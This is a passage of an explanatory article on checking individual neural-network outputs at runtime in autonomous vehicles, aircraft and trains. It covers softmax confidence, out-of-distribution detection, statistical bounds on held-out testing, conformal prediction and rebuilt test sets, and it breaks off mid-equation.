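# Checking individual neural network outputs in operation, and the limits of held-out testing for autonomous systems

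## What held-out testing measures and what a check on each output adds

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such networks interpret camera images for cars, aircraft and robots. Engineers usually judge them by a held-out test, which measures a network's error rate on a set of labelled images that they kept out of its training. In operation, the network receives new, unlabelled images, and safety depends on whether it is right about each one. Runtime monitoring is the field that tries to judge each output as the network produces it. Its methods range from reading the network's own confidence to tracing how much each inner neuron contributed to an output, as layer-wise relevance propagation does.

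### From training set to test score

Suppose, for example, that a delivery van has a camera behind the windscreen and a network that sorts each image into one of four classes: pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or clear road. The engineers collect images, have people label each one with the correct class, and divide the images into a training set, a validation set and a test set.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns an image into an answer. For each training image, the network returns a probability for every class, and the training program computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 for an image of a pedestrian, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The program shifts the weights slightly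 in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. This produces many versions of the network, and the engineers use the validation set to choose one. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, trains its baseline with cross-entropy and then selects the version with the best balanced accuracy on validation images. Because the chosen version was selected for its validation score, that score will tend to be a little better than the network's true performance, so the engineers take the final score from the test set, which played no part in training or selection.

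For n test images x₁ … xₙ with right answers y₁ … yₙ, and a classifier f, the mark is

test error = (number of images with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n.

Suppose the van's classifier gets 20 of 20,000 test images wrong, an error of 0.1%. All 20 mistakes could be cyclists at dusk. If the test set holds only 40 such images, the classifier fails on half of them and still scores 99.9%. And even an engineer who knows about the dusk problem cannot work out from the score whether the image now arriving from the camera is one of the failures. The score belongs to the network and the collection together. (How many test images it takes to support a given claim is a mathematical question with its own proofs.)

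The test average also applies on the road only if the images there resemble those in the test set. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that training, test and live data all come from one distribution. Engineers limit the claim to an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to work, but the training data may cover parts of that domain poorly. In Hodge and colleagues' example, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but a network that saw the sign in only a few training images may not have learned it.

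Engineers also can't rely on counting mistakes after launch, because the right answers are often unavailable in live operation. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, and add that no amount of testing beforehand covers every situation.

### The parts of a per-output check

A per-output check accepts or flags a single output. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write it as a rule that passes on the network's answer if its score g(x) is at least a threshold τ, and filters it out otherwise. Suppose the network in an autonomous van returns "clear road", and a separate program, the monitor, gives that answer a score of 0.62. The engineers have set τ at 0.8, so the van withholds the answer and uses its fallback, which might mean slowing down,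 stopping or handing control to a driver.

The monitor has no correct answers to compare against on the road, so it has to rely on information collected earlier. Pinconschi, Abreu and Gopinath (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, describe the usual workflow. Before launch, engineers run the finished network over labelled data and record something about its behaviour, such as the activations (the values its neurons produce) that typically accompany each class. They turn this record into a rule, which the monitor applies to each new input in operation. Pinconschi and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor built from the training data is suited mainly to inputs that resemble that data. The monitor can therefore be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, just as the network can.

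According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The argument for monitoring the internal representation is that an image may look ordinary and the output may be confident even when the internal features needed for a sound answer are missing.

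### Wrong outputs, unfamiliar inputs and drift

Researchers have used the word "monitoring" for three tasks, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

Finding wrong outputs means checking whether the van's answer for a given image is false. This depends on the network, since a different network would fail on different images. Finding out-of-distribution inputs means checking whether an image is of a kind missing from the training data, which doesn't depend on the network the van carries. Noticing drift means checking whether the whole stream of images has changed since training, which can't be detected from a single image.

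*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs as separate problems. Many later researchers measured how well a method detected unfamiliar inputs and presented the result as protection against errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) showed that unfamiliar inputs and errors do not always coincide. The study brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. If the images at factor 2 count as out-of-distribution, a monitor that rejects them all discards about four correct answers for every error it stops. The same network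 also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, which are as familiar as an input can be.

Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. They tested it with 27 out-of-distribution datasets and two network designs. The easiest case for the detector is an object outside the network's classes, such as a moose, which fits none of the van's four classes, because any answer the network gives is wrong. Even in this case, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because it let through every mistake on in-distribution images. With altered images it did worse, and it also rejected many correct answers.

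*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in fog, in a newer experiment with synthetic aerial images of runways. The experiment paired a runway detector with a monitor that compares an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. In the heaviest simulated fog, the detector was right on about 71% of images, but the monitor rejected about 95% of all images in that fog. It caught nearly all the errors, as would be expected of a monitor that rejects nearly every image. Dario and colleagues defend this behaviour as a precaution, arguing that such conditions are rare. That seems fair for a landing aircraft with a good alternative, but the defence is weak for a van that has to operate in frequent fog.

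Which method looks best also depends on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared ways of estimating uncertainty on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A plain single network was highly competitive at deciding which of its answers to refuse, but several other methods clearly beat it at recognising images from far outside the training data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever distribution the inputs came from. This seems the right standard for a check on each output.

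Detecting drift requires a window of many images. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the relation between inputs and right answers changes, and label drift, where the mix of predicted classes shifts. Moving the delivery van from day to night shifts causes data drift. In Hodge and colleagues' notation, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. If the company decides that people on e-scooters now count as cyclists, the result is concept drift, even though every image may look exactly as before. A drift alarm is a reason to retrain the network or restrict where the van drives, but it doesn't show whether the network is right about the pedestrian ahead.

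### Measuring a check

Two rates describe a check at a fixed threshold. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Raising τ in the van can increase both rates but never lower them, because the monitor still refuses every output it refused before.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the check scores a randomly chosen wrong output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the task is finding unfamiliar inputs, the comparison is between an unfamiliar input and a familiar one, so two AUROCs for the same check may measure different things.

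A vehicle, however, runs at one threshold, and choosing it means trading errors avoided against outputs refused. Coverage is the share of outputs that the check accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve as the main measure, because it also reflects the network's accuracy. Some checks require changes to the network's training, and such a change could raise the AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect.

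Monitors that catch errors can also reject many correct outputs. On Dario and colleagues' ordinary runway test images, the detector erred 20.2% of the time. Three monitors, one for the operational design domain, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for signs of error inside the network, together caught about half of those errors. They also rejected correct outputs on 31% of the test images, which was 39% of all the detector's correct outputs.

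A threshold can also fail to give the intended accuracy when the data change. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of photographs of the retina, used validation data to set a threshold aimed at 95% accuracy among accepted outputs. On test images from the same source, the system accepted 88% and was right on 94.7% of those. On two outside collections it accepted fewer, 67% and 59%, but still far too many to keep accuracy near the target. Only 85.0% and 66.5% of the accepted outputs were correct.

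### Softmax confidence

The simplest per-output check uses a number that the classifier computes anyway. The last layer gives each class a raw score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k).

If the van's network gives scores of 5 for pedestrian, 3 for cyclist, 1 for vehicle and 0 for clear road, softmax converts them to probabilities of roughly 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01. The softmax confidence is the largest of these, 0.86, and the monitor compares it with the threshold.

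Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 against reading a confidence such as 0.86 as an 86% chance of being right. The exponential magnifies small differences, so raising the pedestrian score from 5 to 7 increases the confidence to 0.98. The probabilities must also sum to one, so the network divides the full amount among the known classes even when an image resembles nothing in training. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%. On CIFAR-10, their network's mean confidence on its mistakes was 80%.

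The number works much better for ranking answers. Correct answers tended to have even higher confidence, and the AUROC for finding errors on CIFAR-10 was 0.93. Ten years later, softmax confidence is still hard to beat. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured its AUROC at about 0.88 on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a more modern network, and about 0.85 on average over distorted and otherwise shifted ones. Jaeger and colleagues found in 2022 that none of the more elaborate methods they tested beat it across a realistic range of conditions, and Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar result for medical images. Its obvious weakness is that any threshold high enough to catch confident mistakes would also reject most correct answers.

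Computers round very high confidences to exactly 1, so those confidences can no longer be ranked against each other. For one accurate network on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 with standard 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. A new method that scores above 0.86 may therefore be no better than the existing one without the rounding error.

### When errors are rare

Detection and false alarm rates don't account for how often the network is wrong, which for a good network matters more than anything else about the check. SelfChecker, a 2021 tool, raises an alarm when most of a chosen set of the network's layers point to a different class from the final output. Pinconschi and colleagues cite earlier results on popular image datasets in which it flagged 60.56% of wrong outputs and 2.04% of correct ones, though they had trouble reproducing the tool's results. As an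 example, we can round these rates to 60% and 2% and assume that the van's classifier produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All outputs | 2,058 | 97,942 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,058 alarms, 60 are true, or about 3%. On a worse network, with 5,000 wrong outputs in 100,000, the same check would raise 3,000 true alarms and 1,900 false ones, so 61% would be true. A check can therefore do well on a benchmark where the network errs often, yet raise mostly false alarms on a network accurate enough to drive. For half the alarms in the van to be true at the same 60% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.06%. The AUROC does not show this problem, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted. On handwritten digits, where their network erred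 on 1.7% of images, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.97, but the share of alarms that were true, averaged over all detection rates, was about 48%.

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on the fallback. The check cuts the error rate among accepted outputs from 0.1% to about 0.04% but refuses 2% of outputs. That is well worthwhile if refusal means a second look with another sensor. If refusal means braking, a van whose camera delivers ten images a second would brake unnecessarily about once every five seconds. Neighbouring images are so alike, though, that false alarms would probably come in runs, causing fewer but longer interruptions.

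## What can be proved about held-out tests and about checks on single outputs

The error rate that the van's engineers measured on 20,000 images and the detection rate of their monitor are both estimates. Statistics limits what can be concluded from a finite sample, and some of these limits hold however good the network or the monitor is.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose that a network fails on each input with the same unknown probability p, and that the result on one input has no influence on the next. The chance that n inputs all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who run n inputs and see no failure can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

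(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the van's classifier had made no mistakes on its 20,000 images, the engineers could say with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 0.015%. They would need three million images without a mistake to claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence. One mistake in n images raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two mistakes raise it to about 6.3/n, so a test of three million images with one mistake would not support the claim.

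Only test images of a rare condition can be used to estimate the error rate in that condition. Even if the van's classifier had been right on all 40 images of cyclists at dusk, its error rate on such images could be as high as 7%.

The 95% describes the procedure, which gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time. It doesn't give the chance that future inputs will pass, which also depends on how plausible each value of p was before the test. If every value was equally plausible, then after n inputs have all passed, the chance that the next m also pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After three million passes without a failure, the chance that another three million inputs all pass is therefore only about a half.

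### Miles and flight hours

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

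That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. If deaths occur, the engineers have to estimate a rate, and the relative uncertainty of a count of x events is about 1.96/√x. Estimating the rate to within 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for three claims, all at 95% confidence. In the last row, the test also has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

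| Claim about the cars | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The argument is much stronger for deaths than for crashes, where a few million miles can support a basic claim. The time needed also depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 100 cars was larger than any known in 2016, but 5,000 cars driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in about three months. That fleet would still need about ten years to show a 20% lower death rate.

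Even then the comparison would be rough. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as a fixed number, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list reply from December 2025, adds that some comparisons use autonomous cars driven in low-risk conditions and human averages that include high-risk ones. It also warns that an overall rate may not show where risk is concentrated, much as the van's overall score doesn't show how it performs on cyclists at dusk.

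Aviation sets far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers would wait on average 1.1 million years for a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000. If the system processes ten inputs per second, the target corresponds to a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

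*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observes that dependability requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that rigorous demonstrations are usually missing for the most critical roles. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) concludes that science can justify only relatively modest claims of software reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its top safety level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, June 2025) reports that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents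 are often wrong.

This arithmetic was developed for software in general, but it applies equally to a neural network because it treats the system as a black box. More computing power helps only where engineers can produce realistic inputs and check the answers much faster than real time.

### Where the assumptions break

The 3/n bound assumes that the inputs are independent, that they come from the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Autonomous vehicles tend to violate all three assumptions.

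Consecutive video frames are far from independent. At ten images per second, three million frames amount to 83 hours of driving. Suppose this footage consists of 15,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, and the network gets either every frame in a scene right or every frame wrong. The engineers then have 15,000 trials, and a test with no errors supports a failure rate of at most one in 5,000 instead of one in a million. Frames in real scenes are usually only partly dependent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of frames by a factor that the engineers have to estimate.

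Test images also rarely come straight from operation. The people who assemble a test set may discard blurred images or images whose labels the annotators disputed. Both kinds are probably harder than average, so leaving them out makes the score too optimistic. They may also add extra images of rare hazards, which makes the score too pessimistic. In either case, the bound holds only for the assembled mixture, however large n is.

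A test supports claims only about the software version tested. Retraining the van's network on more cyclists at dusk changes weights throughout the network and could introduce a new mistake with vehicles in daylight, so strictly, n goes back to zero after each update. A company that released new software every month would need about 15,000 cars, driving day and night, to collect 275 million miles on a single version.

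Butler and Finelli used six conventional programs to test whether evidence from earlier versions could be carried over by extrapolating their improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, reaching the aviation target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation seems even less secure for a neural network, because retraining does not remove a single identifiable fault and leave the rest unchanged.

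### Reweighting for a known shift

Engineers can correct for a test set with the wrong mixture if they know how operation differs from it. The correction assumes covariate shift, in which only the mixture of inputs changes. Each test image then gets the weight

w(x) = p_operation(x) / p_test(x),

which says how much more common such an image is in operation than in the test set. The corrected error is the sum of the weights of the misclassified images, divided by n.

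Suppose that images of cyclists at dusk make up 0.2% of the van's test set and account for all 20 of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose also that they make up 10% of images on a new route. Each of these images then gets a weight of 50, and every other image gets a weight of about 0.9. The corrected error is 20 × 50 / 20,000, or 5%, compared with the original 0.1%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 3,400 here instead of 20,000. Nearly all of the estimate depends on the 40 dusk images. Their error rate is 50%, give or take about 15 percentage points, so the error rate on the new route could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 6.5%.

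If the test set contains no snow, reweighting cannot work for snow at all. The denominator p_test(x) is zero, and there are no images to which a weight could apply. Suppose that 2% of operation takes place in snow. The total error is

0.98 × (error without snow) + 0.02 × (error in snow),

and the error in snow could be anything between 0 and 100%. The engineers can add the full two percentage points as a worst case, but for a target of one in a million that is useless. They also have to know that it snows 2% of the time. For conditions that nobody has thought of, even this share is unknown.

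The weights are hard to estimate because no one can write down the probability of a camera image. Engineers would instead compare broad categories such as weather and time of day, or train a second classifier to distinguish test images from live ones. Both approaches can miss a difference that affects the network's output.

### A worked case on the railway

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a technical report from the University of Bremen, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) tried to show that a system meets a safety target with less testing than a direct demonstration would need. Their example was a driverless freight train, travelling at up to 120 km/h, whose cameras must detect obstacles on the track. The dangerous failure is reporting "no obstacle" when there is one, and they set its tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the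 3/n bound, showing this directly would take 30 million hours without such a failure, or about 3,400 years for one train.

Each module in the design by Peleska and colleagues has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. If the channels contradict each other, a voting component signals a fault and the train can slow or stop. Three of these modules must also agree with each other. Peleska and colleagues calculate that this arrangement achieves a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour even if all the sensors are cameras.

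If each of two channels misses one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. Engineers can support the 1-in-1,000 claim for each channel with about 3,000 trials without a miss, whereas testing the one-in-a-million claim directly would take three million. This reduction in testing depends entirely on the two channels' misses being independent.

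The independence assumption can easily fail. Suppose that difficult light occurs in 1% of cases, and that each channel misses 10% of obstacles in that light and none otherwise. Each channel then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. In the difficult light, both miss the same obstacle 1% of the time, even if they are independent there. Together they miss one obstacle in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the rate predicted by multiplying their overall rates. Butler and Finelli objected to the same assumption in 1993, when designers proposed running several separately written programs side by side. No feasible experiment can justify the assumption at such low failure rates.

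Peleska and colleagues address this in two ways. They expect the sensors to recognise fog, snow or sandstorms from images that are blank or resemble white noise, and the train then stops. For other conditions, they determine which pixels led each channel to its result and apply a chi-squared test, a standard statistical test for dependence. If the test indicates that the channels' pixels are related, the network needs retraining or a different structure.

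The step from independent pixels to independent errors is the weakest part of the argument. One channel could rely on a vehicle's wheels and the other on its radiator grille, and both could fail because the vehicle is dark. A test that finds no dependence in a few thousand images also cannot rule out the small dependence that would invalidate an error rate of one in a million. The method also needs reliable pixel explanations, and their reliability has to be shown separately.

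The report handles unknown conditions more carefully. It uses a mathematical analysis of the network's layers to divide the possible images into classes, each containing images that the network treats alike, and tests every known class. It also allows for a class that the tests have missed. If p is the estimated probability of a dangerous error and pᵤ is the probability that an image belongs to an undiscovered class, the safe estimate is p + pᵤ, which assumes that the network gets every image in the undiscovered class wrong. Larger samples make pᵤ smaller, for much the same reason as in the 3/n bound. If n random images all fall into known classes, undiscovered classes probably account for less than 3/n of such images. This applies only to images from the same source as the sample. For example, if nobody photographed the track in snow, a small pᵤ is not evidence that the known classes cover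 snowy conditions.

### Conformal prediction

All of these bounds concern rates over many inputs. Conformal prediction comes closer to a check on a single output, because it gives a range of answers for each input and guarantees how often these ranges will contain the right answer.

Suppose that the van has a second network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

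1. The engineers train the network on one part of their labelled data and keep another part, the calibration set, aside.
2. For each of the n calibration images, they calculate the size of the network's error. With nine images, the errors in metres might be 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 3.0.
3. They choose how often the range may be wrong, α, and find the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1) in the sorted list, rounding up. For α = 0.2 this is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth error is 1.6 metres.
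4. In operation, the van reports each estimate plus or minus 1.6 metres. If the network estimates 14 metres, the range is 12.4 to 15.6 metres.

The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth calibration error. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how accurate it is, so a poor network's ranges contain the right answer just as often as a good one's, but they are wider.

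A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration images. With nine, it would require the tenth error in a list of nine, so the method returns an infinite range. The 80% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With only nine images, there is about a 7% chance of drawing a set whose ranges contain the right answer less than 60% of the time. This variation shrinks as the calibration set grows.

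For a classifier, the prediction is a set of classes instead of a range. A common score for a calibration image is 1 minus the softmax probability of the correct class. If calibration gives a threshold of 0.9, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.1. For the image that the van's classifier rated 0.86 pedestrian and 0.12 cyclist, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. A monitor could accept an output when the set contains one class and flag it when the set contains more.

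The guarantee does not carry over to the outputs that such a monitor accepts. If 50 of 100 images get a set with one class and the rest get larger sets, a 95% guarantee allows about five sets to omit the right class, and all five could be among the single-class sets. The van would then be wrong on 10% of the outputs it accepted.

This symmetry, called exchangeability, also fails in the situations that break the 3/n bound. The retina classifier described earlier shows what can happen to a threshold when the source of the data changes. Engineers can weight the conformal calculation to account for covariate shift, but this doesn't cover conditions missing from the calibration set.

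### Why the guarantee cannot hold for each input

Even when nothing has changed since calibration, the guarantee holds only on average across cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected effect of a drug. The ranges could be right 95% of the time overall and never right for patients under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

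In symbols, the average guarantee for a range C(X) and a right answer Y is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

while a patient, or a pedestrian in front of the van, would want

P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for the particular input x. Barber and colleagues credit earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman with proving that no useful method can give this second guarantee for every possible distribution. If no exact input has a positive probability of occurring, any method that does so must produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input.

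This is because a finite sample almost never contains the exact input in question. Nearby inputs may all have had errors below 1.6 metres, but unless we assume that similar inputs have similar errors, the error at x could be anything. A method guaranteed to be right under every possibility therefore has to include every possible error in its answer.

Barber and colleagues compromised by requiring the guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, but not for smaller groups. An easy way to achieve this is to make the method wrong on at most αδ of all inputs. Even if every mistake then falls in one group of size δ, the method is wrong on at most α of that group. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the engineers need 99.5% coverage overall instead of 95%. For groups of 1%, they need 99.95%. That takes at least 1,999 calibration images to give a finite range, and the range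 will often be very wide.

Their main theorem shows that any method that meets the requirement for all groups cannot produce ranges much narrower, on average, than those of this simple approach or a randomised variant of it. The requirement is so severe because "all groups" includes arbitrary collections of dissimilar images, and one of these might consist largely of the images on which the method fails.

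Per-output checks can still be useful, because a monitor can rank outputs well on real data, as softmax confidence does. The theorem shows that, without assumptions about how inputs and answers are related, no method can give a narrow range with a certified chance of containing the right answer for each input, or for every sizeable group of inputs.

### When a monitor can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs

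An impossibility result also applies to methods that try to avoid the problem by rejecting anything unfamiliar and making claims only about the rest. A small example shows how it arises.

Suppose that half of the images in operation are unfamiliar, and that 10% of the familiar images are dim and blurred. In the first case, all the unfamiliar images are dim and blurred too. The best detector then rejects every dim, blurred image, including the familiar ones, which make up 5% of all images. In the second case, no unfamiliar images are dim and blurred, so the best detector accepts every dim, blurred image. The training set contains only familiar images, so it is the same in both cases, and training produces the same detector. If that detector accepts dim, blurred images, it wrongly accepts half of all images in the first case, and if it rejects them, it wrongly rejects 5% of all images in the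 second. More training data would not help, because the cases differ only in the unfamiliar images, which the training set leaves out.

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, developed a general theory of this problem. They call detection learnable if some training procedure, using only familiar examples, approaches the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, for every distribution of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Even without overlap, learning can fail when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors has limited flexibility, roughly because unfamiliar inputs may lie in gaps in the training sample.

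They also give conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, the inputs to be detected don't overlap with the rest, and the detectors are flexible enough to draw any boundary. Digital images of a fixed size meet the first condition. But a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and a result about what happens as the sample grows gives little assurance at any practical sample size.

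A detector can still do well at spotting the unfamiliar images in a particular benchmark. Given the theorem, its AUROC is best read as a result about those images, and applying it to the road requires a reason to think the unfamiliar inputs there resemble them.

### What extra assumptions recover

The most practical assumption is that engineers can name in advance the groups that matter, such as daylight, dusk and night. They then calibrate separately for each group, and the conformal guarantee holds on average within each. This can require a lot of data. Four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and five types of road make 100 groups, and 95% coverage needs at least 19 calibration images in each. The van must also identify which group it is in, and coverage can still fall short in some smaller part of a group because the guarantee applies only to the group's average.

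Barber and colleagues also consider groups of similar inputs, each made up of all inputs within some distance of a central one. Whether the ranges can be narrow enough to be useful depends on the groups' VC dimension, the largest number of points that they can separate in every possible way. For inputs described by d numbers, the VC dimension is d + 1. If it is at least 2n + 2, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee again requires ranges as wide as those of the simple approach. If it is much smaller than δn/log²(n), useful ranges are possible.

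A raw 100-by-100 greyscale image has d = 10,000, so the guarantee cannot be useful with fewer than about 5,000 labelled images. For groups of 10%, the favourable condition requires well over 30 million images, ignoring unknown constants in the theorem. Engineers could instead measure similarity with about ten features from inside the network, which reduces the VC dimension to about 11. But each group then contains images with similar values for those features. If the features do not distinguish a cyclist at dusk from an empty road, both end up in the same group, and the guarantee holds only on average across them.

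Other assumptions are about the data. If the relation between inputs and answers changes smoothly, methods that average over nearby examples can approach the guarantee for each input as the sample grows. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate coverage by assuming that the errors follow a mixture of distributions. Engineers would have to justify either assumption on other grounds, because their conclusions about unseen inputs would depend on it.

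Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead collect data from the new environment. They treat a whole run of the vehicle as one sample, so they don't count neighbouring frames as independent trials. From runs in the original environment, they calculate confidence intervals for how often the vision system makes errors of each size. These intervals define a family of possible systems, and a program calculates β, the highest chance of an unsafe run for any system in that family. They then use recorded runs from the new environment to calculate a probability, 1 − γ, that the system's behaviour there still lies within the family. They conclude with confidence 1 − γ that the vehicle completes a run in the new environment safely with probability at least 1 − β.

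If the new environment differs too much, γ rises and the statement becomes weaker, which is better than a guarantee that stops applying without warning. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The method reliably distinguished runs in the original conditions from runs in altered ones. Both tasks are much simpler than driving in traffic, and the method assumes that the engineers know exactly how the vehicle responds to its controls. It also needs recorded runs from the new environment that include the vehicle's true position, so it can support a decision to operate in a new town but cannot certify the current camera image.

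## New test data and field records

The bounds in the last section assume that test inputs and live inputs come from the same source. To find out how unreliable a test score is when they don't, researchers have collected new data for networks that had already passed their tests. There are also records of crashes, traffic violations and recalls involving vehicles on public roads, and in some of these cases a monitor failed to raise an alarm in time.

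### Rebuilt test sets

The smallest change an engineer could make to the test data is to build a second test set in the same way as the first. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. They then tested classifiers from the previous decade on both the old and the new images.

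All of them were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test | Network | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet | Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
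| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. For a safety claim, the relative increase in errors matters more than the percentage-point drop in accuracy.

Recht and colleagues split the gap between the two scores into three parts. If L_S is the error on the old test set, L_S′ the error on the new one, and L_D and L_D′ the true error rates on the two sources of images, then

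L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

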